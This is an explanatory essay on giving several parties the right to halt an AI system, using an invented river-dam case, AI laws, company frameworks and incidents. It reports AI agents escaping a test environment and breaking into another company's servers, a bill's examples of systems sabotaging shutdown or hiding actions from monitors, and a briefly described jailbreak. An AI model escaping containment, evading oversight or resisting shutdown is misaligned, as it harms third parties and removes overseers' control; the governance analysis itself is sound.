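# Giving many actors the right to stop an AI system: conflicting halts and how to settle them

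## What is a stop right, and why give it to many actors?

A stop right is the recognised authority to order an AI system, or part of it, to stop. A person or body with this right is a stop-holder. The organisation running the system is the obvious candidate, but lawmakers and engineers can also give the right to others, such as the firm that built the system, a regulator, a regional government, or people the system affects. Giving several actors the right guards against a single controller who fails to act. But it also lets more people halt a system that was working properly, contradict one another's orders, or threaten a halt to get something they want.

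### Rights, halts and rules

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping an AI system is a practice, and that the red button people usually picture is only a device. The practice requires someone who has the authority to press the button, knows when to press it, and answers for it afterwards. An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could defend its own servers, but it had no stop right over OpenAI's agents.

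A halt is the interruption of all or part of a running system. A veto is the power to prevent an action or a deployment before it begins. A halt occurred in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. The same month, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. This was close to a veto, but the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on, and OpenAI could presumably have refused. A halt may disrupt people who already depend on the system, whereas a veto leaves things as they were.

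Scope is what a stop order covers, which can be one action, one function, one region or the whole system. *Killswitch Protocols*, an essay by Alston, Killian and David on the design of shutdown mechanisms, gives the example of stock exchanges, which can suspend trading in a single company's shares or in everything at once. A halt can also affect more than the order covers. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring access on July 1.

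When several people hold stop rights over the same system, a rule must set how many of them have to order a stop before it halts. Under an independent stop rule, one holder's order is enough (1-of-n, where n is the number of holders). Toyota ran its assembly lines this way, letting the worker at any station stop the whole line. Under a threshold rule, at least k of the n holders must agree before the system halts (k-of-n). A strike is roughly similar, since it works only if a large part of the workforce walks out, although nobody fixes k in advance.

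If a halt needs the agreement of k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With nine holders, blocking a halt takes seven refusals if the threshold is three, but only one if the threshold is nine. Requiring full consensus therefore lets any one holder keep the system running against the wishes of all the others, even though it sounds like the careful option.

### An invented river

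In this invented example, a river rises in the Uplands, runs through the Gorge, crosses the Plain and reaches the sea in the Delta. Dams along the river store water for towns, farms and power stations, and an AI system sets how much water each dam releases, hour by hour.

The system has nine stop-holders. The first three are the operator, which runs the dams from day to day; the developer, which built the AI system and maintains it; and the national regulator. Each of the four regions also has a regional steward, a person or body answerable for how the system affects that region. The last two are community representatives, who speak for people living with the system's effects. The irrigating farmers of the Plain elected one, and the fishing villages of the Delta chose the other by custom.

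Their narrowest order ends a single release and closes the gates on one dam. Their widest stops the AI system entirely, and the operator's staff then set every gate by hand.

Neither order stops the water from moving. Suppose heavy rain has nearly filled the Uplands reservoir, and the system opens the gates to make room. The river rises against the Plain's levees, and the Plain's steward orders the release to stop. That protects the Plain for the night, but the reservoir keeps rising towards the villages on its shore. If the rain lasts, the operator may have to release far more water at once than the system had been releasing. In a drought, closing the same gates saves water for the Uplands but leaves the Delta short. No gate setting counts as "off" for everybody, so the river is a harder case than Toyota's assembly line, where a stop wastes money and time but the half-built cars stay where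 they are.

### Everyone together, or anyone alone

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research directions that might reduce the danger of AI to human survival, Critch and Krueger (2020) leave open which rule should apply when many people share charge of one AI system. By "control" they mean the stop-gap measures, most obviously shutdown, left to those people once they can no longer understand the system properly or get it to follow instructions. They write that a shutdown command should perhaps require full consensus among all the overseeing stakeholders for some systems, while for others perhaps any stakeholder should be able to issue one alone. In the invented river example, these rules are 9-of-9 and 1-of-9.

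The survey does not specify which rule suits which systems. It allows that a committee could take many forms but gives only the two extremes as examples. The reasons for leaning either way are spread across neighbouring sections.

Most of those reasons favour letting each stakeholder stop the system alone. Imagine two groups, each willing to expose the public to some risk for a goal that only it cares about. A disaster would hurt both of them. If both help govern the system, both will argue for public safety, but only one will argue for each private goal. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest building systems that people can shut down safely and easily, and authorising every member of a diverse committee to start the shutdown. They also suggest that rivals could trade control. An "Alpha Institute" worried about what a "Beta Institute" might do with a new technology could give Beta some direct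 control over Alpha's use of it in return for the same control over Beta's.

Their analogy for this is a hiring committee, which will usually drop a candidate if one member objects strongly enough, because that objection may reflect a problem the whole company would have. The analogy fits a veto well but a halt less well, because rejecting a candidate leaves the company as it was, whereas halting a dam controller affects the river.

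Critch and Krueger argue that the committee should deliberate in private. A member who suspects that the system has gone wrong may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the others might vote it down, and if the system might learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder. This concern is also an argument against requiring consensus, since a member who can act alone doesn't need to persuade anybody first.

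But they also warn of two risks. Stakeholders who doubt or disagree about whether a system is working may shut it down so often that it becomes useless and no longer worth sharing. And when a society depends heavily on a system, the power to threaten its shutdown is easy to abuse. So they would grant shutdown access, if at all, only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would likely make it revocable. They also treat the second risk as a general argument against building AI systems whose surprise shutdown would cause widespread harm. The river system is one of these, as are many others that people will want to build anyway.

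### Four reasons to spread the right

The people who notice a problem first are often not the people in charge. Stopping a Toyota line was very expensive, and restarting it could take a long time, yet the company left the decision to whoever stood at the station. Alston and colleagues credit this with better performance because each worker knew things that managers did not. They offer no figures, and they think the practice probably worked only because workers and managers trusted each other. The pattern looks similar in AI. Perez observes that banks, hospitals and airlines run into a model's errors before the firm that made the model does. On the invented river, the Delta's fishers might notice salt water creeping upstream while the developer's engineers still saw normal readings.

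This doesn't quite show that the fishers need a stop right, since they may only need someone to listen. California took roughly that approach with its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. A recommendation is enough if the operator takes it seriously and there is time to spare. The case for a full stop right gets stronger when the operator is less likely to listen or there is less time.

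If only one actor can stop an AI system, that actor may fail to act, or may answer to someone who profits from keeping the system running. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents in which an AI system was central to some harm. In 972 of them nothing stopped the system, and in 340 of those a stop was available but nobody used it. These counts are uncertain because two language models did the first round of coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases before Perez resolved their disagreements. The 340 cases also don't show that a second actor with the right to stop the system would have acted where the first did not.

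A crowd sometimes fails to stop a machine even when anyone in it could. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone present could press, so it followed a pure independent stop rule. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Critch and Krueger warn of a similar problem, that involving more groups can diffuse responsibility for dangers that concern everyone.

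Still, the 241 cases in which something did stop the system are fairly encouraging for the idea of giving many actors a stop right. Companies and other private institutions made the decision in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cut-off stopped the system in the remaining 32. No single route accounts for a third of the cases. As Perez points out, the developer also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping its model running, which is an obvious reason not to leave everything to it, even though it usually knows the model best.

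A stop right also gives its holder power. "Who controls the killswitch also controls the system's survival," write Alston and colleagues, and that control becomes more valuable as more people depend on the system. They argue that a shutdown mechanism best restrains the powerful when a different class of participants from the one in charge holds it, as workers hold the right to strike. Critch and Krueger add that competing companies or states have more reason to race to build their own systems if they cannot share control of one. States may also never create an organisation with the power to issue shutdown commands if they cannot agree on who would govern it.

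But how spreading the right changes power depends on the rule. Under an independent stop rule, one party can no longer decide alone to keep the system running, but any holder can stop it alone. A threshold above one prevents any single holder from stopping the system, but it lets a large enough group of holders keep the system running by refusing to join a stop. In the invented river example, the Delta would want the independent rule if its complaint is that the operator ignores it, and a threshold if its complaint is that the Uplands can shut off its water at will.

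The remaining reason is that people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it. If a decision could flood your house, it is partly your decision. Critch and Krueger touch on this only lightly, listing the fair representation of diverse views as a motive institutions might have for governing a system together, rather than as a right of residents. Unlike the other three reasons, this reason doesn't depend on residents knowing more than the operator or acting faster, and it would hold even if the operator never made a mistake.

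Current AI law mostly grants a narrower right than a stop right, letting people contest decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan. Perez thinks this is the right remedy for a loan, because the applicant wants the decision revisited and doesn't need the model halted. It makes much less sense for a flood, where a single decision to release water affects the whole town. Even so, giving townspeople a say can mean a hearing or a vote rather than a stop right, and how much regional stewards and community representatives can claim is a separate question.

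The one worry against all four reasons is that each new holder can also stop the system wrongly, and on a river a wrong stop can flood a village.

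## Who can stop an AI system today?

No existing law would give all nine stop-holders on the invented river their stop rights. The companies that build and run an AI system control most of the points where it can be stopped, and a few governments can order those companies to act. Residents can mostly only complain or go to court.

### Six places to halt a running system

An interruption site is a point where someone can halt a running system. Perez lists six for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Such a system has two main parts, a model and the program around it. The model can only request that an email be sent, for example, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends it. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers, so halting the whole system can require several companies to act.

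| Interruption site | Who usually controls it | What may carry on after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The organisation running the system | The program, which may retry or find another tool or route |
| The program's server | The organisation running the system, or a cloud company | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
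| The model's servers | The model's developer | The program, along with requests it has already sent to its tools |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying chips and not running them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Any part of the system on a different supply |

In the invented river example, suppose the developer runs the model in its own data centre, while the operator runs the program that sends commands to the gates. At noon the model sends a command to open the Gorge dam's gates for six hours, and the program passes it on. At one o'clock the developer takes the model offline. This doesn't cancel the command, so the gates will stay open until six unless the operator sends a new command or closes them by hand. Even if the operator does so at once, an hour's worth of water is already on its way to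 the Plain.

No halt at any site reverses what a system has already done, such as sending emails or making payments. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need to work out what happened.

The list isn't complete. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had been communicating through a shared store of software components, which they had permission to read but not to change. That channel was another place to interrupt them. The table also doesn't give an order for shutting things down, and neither does any law that Perez examined.

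Some researchers want to make it easier to stop AI systems through their processors by building chips that run only while the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a licence. This would reverse the usual default, since the system would stop unless someone agreed to let it continue. Whoever decides on renewals would also have a great deal of power.

### What the law provides

Perez looked for stop rules in forty documents that govern AI. He chose laws and international agreements written mainly to govern AI systems or services, and added technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He left out older areas of law that now also cover AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a particular kind of output. The sample doesn't cover every country, and it includes several laws that have been enacted but are not yet in force.

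Only seven of the forty laws contain a binding stop requirement. A law counted if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required companies to build in the means of halting. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Thirteen of the other thirty-three are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, so seven in forty probably understates how often lawmakers have considered stopping AI systems. Without those thirteen, the share would be seven in twenty-seven, which is still low.

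Only three of the seven provide a way to halt the running AI system itself: Vietnam's law, the EU AI Act and the older of the two Korean laws, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four mostly provide ways to stop a service or someone's use of it. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Under California's law, if a company licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer include the required disclosure in its output, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the company must stop using the system. Other licensees can keep using it.

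The EU AI Act gives the right to stop a high-risk AI system to private organisations, not public authorities. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply in full, Article 14(4)(e) will require the provider, usually the firm that built the system, to include "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A human overseer at the organisation using the system may press the button. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is a serious omission for a system controlling something like a dam, or specify what evidence the overseer needs.

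Article 26(5) adds a duty for the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the national authority. But the provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find dangers the instructions don't cover.

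Public authorities mainly control whether a system can stay on the market. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can require a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling a system already in use. The company may have up to fifteen working days to comply, which is a long time in an emergency such as a flood, and the authority steps in itself only if the company does too little. For general-purpose models, which have many uses, Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

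Korea's informatization act gives the state something closer to an emergency stop right. Under Article 60, the head of any central administrative agency may request an emergency shutdown from anyone who develops, uses or provides a system, "if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies." The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution has the job of using it. The same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies build in a means of emergency shutdown, so an agency could request a shutdown that a company had no way to carry out, and that might well count as good cause.

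Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to end a violation, but the law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision about research funding.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping AI systems between companies and the state. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of these responsibilities in any national law he examined. Its main weakness is that Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. A more cautious temporary rule, for systems already running when the law took effect,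 lets the authority request a suspension over a risk of serious harm.

### Proposals in Washington and London

The United States has no AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export controls instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill numbered H.R. 9917, would create that power for the largest systems. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

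These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps through the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

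But the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds don't require any damage, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator never intended. A system that looked likely to kill people but had done none of these things would not qualify. The definition also excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would count, because it began in a test but reached another company's servers.

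Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving Homeland Security direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve its operating records and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, or go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no such appeal to a hospital or town that depends on the system.

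A dam controller might use a model that the bill covers, but the dams' operator probably wouldn't be a covered company, because it doesn't sell access to the model. An order would then have to go to the model's developer, which might know very little about the river. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. It also mentions moving whatever depends on the system to a backup as an option.

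By October 5, the bill had gained cosponsors but not reached a roll-call vote, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them on September 16 and that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on September 24.

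The UK government has rejected the idea of a kill switch for AI. MPs had asked for a legal power to shut AI down in an emergency, and Lord Clement-Jones warned in September that Britain's security services and regulators had no quick legal way to force a shutdown. The Cabinet Office replied that it "cannot simply turn AI off," according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, relaying a BBC report. Even if Britain blocked a model or shut down some infrastructure, someone could host the same model elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that you would have to find all of it before you could shut it down.

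This is a good argument against expecting a national switch to protect a country from AI in general, but a much weaker one against a right to stop one particular system. Someone abroad could run a copy of the river's model, but the copy wouldn't be connected to the dams.

### What companies have promised

Companies can stop their own models without anyone's permission, and sometimes do. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. Anthropic rolled back some of the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 and froze certain training environments in April, but disclosed neither decision until August.

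It is much harder to find anyone who could force a halt over the objections of the company's management. The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly cover decisions about what to build or release, so the powers they describe are closer to vetoes than to halts. In two of the three scenarios its framework describes for competitors' behavior, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. As Perez points out, none of the three provides for halting a model that is already running, so none gives a board, a safety committee or an outside evaluator the power to do so.

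Even a commitment to halt development may not stop it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued development.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is increasing, but it doesn't yet include the right to stop a system. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. Later that month President Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord recommending that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not mention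 halting a system. An embedded evaluator may notice trouble early, but would still have to persuade someone else to act.

### Authority without means, and means without authority

The right to stop an AI system is of little use if its holder can't carry out or compel a stop. Of the 972 incidents in which nothing stopped a harmful system, Perez classed 632 as cases where a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to compel or carry out a stop. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the means first.

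These figures suggest that legislation could supply the missing piece in most cases, but the pattern reverses for systems like the one on the invented river. Among autonomous systems that caused physical harm, the missing piece was technical in 22 cases and legal in only 2. These numbers are small, and Perez didn't plan the comparison in advance. The larger figure for legal gaps is also uncertain, because his coding rules treated the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem by default. One of the two language models used for coding cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of screening such content would count many of them as technical.

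Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reports. An untested method may still work, but these organisations may not find out until an emergency.

The law can also move the duty to stop a system away from the company best able to do it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its legal provider. Suppose the operator in the invented river example substantially modifies the developer's system. The operator then has the provider's duty to correct, disable or recall the system, while the developer still runs the model on its own servers. The developer must give the operator information, cooperation and reasonable technical access, but mainly for checking that the system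 meets the Act's requirements. The Act has no provision on the developer's role in an emergency stop.

Several parties may have to act together, and the Act handles this mainly by specifying who must notify whom. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents are measured in days (ten if someone has died), and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. California and New York have a similar gap. Their laws require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but don't give the state offices that receive the reports the power to halt the model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

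Without a duty to act, cooperation depends on goodwill. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Perez would require whoever controls each interruption site to maintain a means of stopping the system and to use it when ordered. He would also give a public agency emergency power over cloud companies and other infrastructure suppliers.

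Some systems have the opposite problem and stop for people who have no right to stop them. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down. Without checking who he was, the agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Each additional stop-holder is another person someone could impersonate. With nine stop-holders on the invented river, the dams would need a reliable way to check who had sent an order and whether that person was entitled to give it.

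### Regions and residents

None of the seven binding laws gives community representatives the right to stop an AI system, and none specifically gives it to regional governments. Vietnam's law refers to competent state agencies, which might include regional ones. Korea's Article 60 covers only central agencies.

California comes closest to giving local officials the power to stop an AI system. If a developer revokes a company's licence under the AI Transparency Act and the company keeps using the system, a county counsel or city attorney can ask a court to order it to stop. But the court decides, and the law only concerns missing disclosures.

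Everyone else can file a complaint or a lawsuit. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who believes that a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. A court can order a halt, as one in Brazil did in 2022 for facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. But lawsuits are slow, so they work better against a camera system that will still be there next month than against a release of water tonight.

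Even California's PAUSE Act, a proposal to protect vulnerable users that never became law, would have left the decision to resume a chatbot with the company running it. A companion chatbot would have had to stop responding after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a human moderator, employed by the company or acting as its agent, had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

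If the EU's rules for high-risk systems applied to the AI system on the invented river, the operator would have to suspend the system when it had reason to think the system posed a risk. The developer would have to correct, disable or recall the system if it broke the rules. The regulator could order a recall. The four regional stewards and the two community representatives could complain to the regulator.

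## In what ways can stop orders conflict?

Stop orders conflict when the operator can't obey all of them, or when one clashes with an authorised decision to keep running or restart all or part of the system. Orders can also overlap without conflicting. If the Plain's steward halts one dam on the invented river and the regulator halts the whole AI system, the operator can obey both by stopping everything.

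Stop orders can conflict in five ways. One holder of a stop right may order a halt while another authority orders the system to continue. Two holders may order halts that require incompatible safe states, or the same steps in a different sequence. A halt meant for one region may shut the system down in every region. A partial halt may leave linked parts running without the part that kept them safe. One authority may approve a restart while another's halt is still in force.

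### Stop against continue

In the earlier example of a storm on the invented river, the Plain's steward orders the Uplands release to stop although the reservoir is nearly full. The national regulator, which is responsible for dam safety, orders the release to continue because water flowing over the Uplands dam could destroy it. The operator can't obey both orders, and closing the gates halfway would disobey both.

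A stop order can conflict with an order to keep running only if somebody has the authority to give the second order, and a stop right doesn't include that authority. If the Uplands steward only objects to the Plain's stop order, the operator still obeys the order under an independent stop rule. Under a threshold rule, the objection matters only because it leaves one fewer holder who might agree to a stop.

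The steward and the regulator may agree on every water level and still give opposite orders, because they are responsible for different people. Better information therefore wouldn't necessarily resolve the conflict. Before the rain starts, the operator needs a rule about which order takes priority.

### Two ways to be stopped

Holders who all want the system stopped may still disagree about what "stopped" means. Suppose the AI system on the invented river starts sending erratic commands. Water takes four hours to travel from the Uplands dam to the Gorge dam, and the Gorge reservoir has room for only two hours' worth of it. The Plain's steward orders the Gorge gates shut immediately. The Gorge's steward orders the Uplands gates shut first and the Gorge gates left open for at least two more hours, so that the water already on its way doesn't spill over the dam. Both stewards want the AI system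 off and every gate closed by morning, but their orders conflict for two hours, which may be long enough to flood the Plain.

Ordinary machinery has the same problem. Perez points out that machinery standards distinguish cutting the power at once from a controlled stop, which cuts it only after the machine has wound down. In a chemical plant, cutting the power at once can cause the leak or explosion that the shutdown was meant to prevent. If one person presses the button for an immediate power cut and another presses the one for a controlled stop, their orders conflict even though both buttons stop the plant.

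British trains handle this by separating raising the alarm from deciding where to stop. According to Perez, an alarm pulled at a platform puts the brakes on. Anywhere else it only alerts the driver, who may stop at once or continue to the next station so that people can get off safely. A similar division on the river would let any of the nine holders halt the AI system without letting each choose the order in which the gates close.

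### A halt for some that stops everyone

Now suppose the Delta's gauges are giving false readings, and the Delta's steward orders the AI system to stop controlling the dam there. The model plans releases from all the dams together, and the developer cannot leave one out, so it takes the model offline to obey the order. The Uplands, the Gorge and the Plain lose the system too, although nobody there wanted it stopped.

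The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 had the same effect. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

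On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately, and covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

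An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, because it feared for national security, and because Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic instead describes a jailbreak of Fable. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, but Fortune (2026) reports that officials still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

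Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company thought this was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

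Anthropic's later tests supported its side. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government's case is harder to assess because the government never published the order or disclosed a specific finding. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

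The government restored access in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

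The government's order covered one group, but Anthropic obeyed it by stopping the models for everyone. This wasn't a conflict between stopping and continuing, because Anthropic's wish to keep the models running had no legal force against the order. If another authority had required Anthropic to keep the models available to an American hospital, the company couldn't have obeyed both orders, even though the government's order didn't cover the hospital's American staff.

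People outside the United States had even less say. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the order cut Britain off without warning, and Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a legally prohibited service without owing its customers anything. A British firm that relied on Fable couldn't appeal to its own government, which hadn't made the decision, and would have struggled to recover its losses from Anthropic.

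### A halt that stops too little

Narrowing a halt makes it less likely to affect bystanders, but it can also leave a dangerous part of a system running without the part that kept it safe. In the invented river example, one part of the AI system forecasts rain and another sets the gates. The system has twice released irrigation water ahead of forecast storms that never came, so the farmers' representative orders the forecasting part to stop. The rest of the system keeps running. Without forecasts, it sets the gates for dry weather and lets the reservoirs fill. When a real storm arrives, the reservoirs have no room for the water.

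The farmers' representative ordered exactly what the farmers wanted, and nobody ordered the gates to keep running without forecasts. The halt conflicts with the standing permission for everything else to continue. The operator can easily miss this conflict, because they can obey the halt without receiving a second order that contradicts it.

A train disaster in Quebec happened in much this way. Perez recounts that on the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. With the locomotive shut down, the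 air brakes lost pressure, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

Shutting down a burning locomotive was sensible by itself, but it was a mistake to treat the locomotive as separate from the seventy-odd heavy vehicles it was helping to hold in place. Regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains, including a Canadian ban on leaving locomotives unattended on a main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. A partial halt of the river's AI system would need a comparable rule, such as a list of the functions that must stop together.

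### A restart against a standing halt

Suppose a faulty gauge makes the AI system on the invented river misread the level of the Gorge reservoir. The regulator and the Gorge's steward each place a hold on the system. A hold is a recorded stop order that stays in force until it expires or someone releases or lifts it. The operator replaces the gauge, and the regulator clears the system to restart. The steward wants to see the new gauge work through a night of rain first.

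Whether these decisions conflict depends on what the regulator's clearance means. If it only releases the regulator's own hold, the system stays off until the steward's hold ends too, and the operator can obey both. If it is an order to restart, the operator must disobey either the regulator or the steward.

Whether a new halt violates a court ruling can depend on the ruling's wording, as a dispute over oil drilling shows. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the halt, criticising the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew its order and issued a second one to the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed, because the ruling had blocked only the first order and did not forbid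 another. Perez adds that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The companies had won in court but still couldn't drill. On the river, an arbiter who overturned the Gorge steward's hold would likewise have to decide whether the steward could impose another the next morning, and whether that would require new evidence.

### When countries disagree

Regulators in different countries often halt the same product at different times and allow it back at different times. Each regulator has usually decided only for its own territory, so a restart in one country doesn't conflict with a halt still in force in another.

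| System | Who halted it | Halted | Allowed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 2021 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | United States | March 13, 2019 | November 2020 |
| ChatGPT | Italy | March 31, 2023 | April 28, 2023 |
| Grok | Indonesia | January 10, 2026 | February 1, 2026, with conditions |
| Grok | Malaysia | January 11, 2026 | January 23, 2026 |
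| Grok | Philippines | January 15, 2026 | Reports differ |

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. People in the rest of Europe could use ChatGPT throughout.

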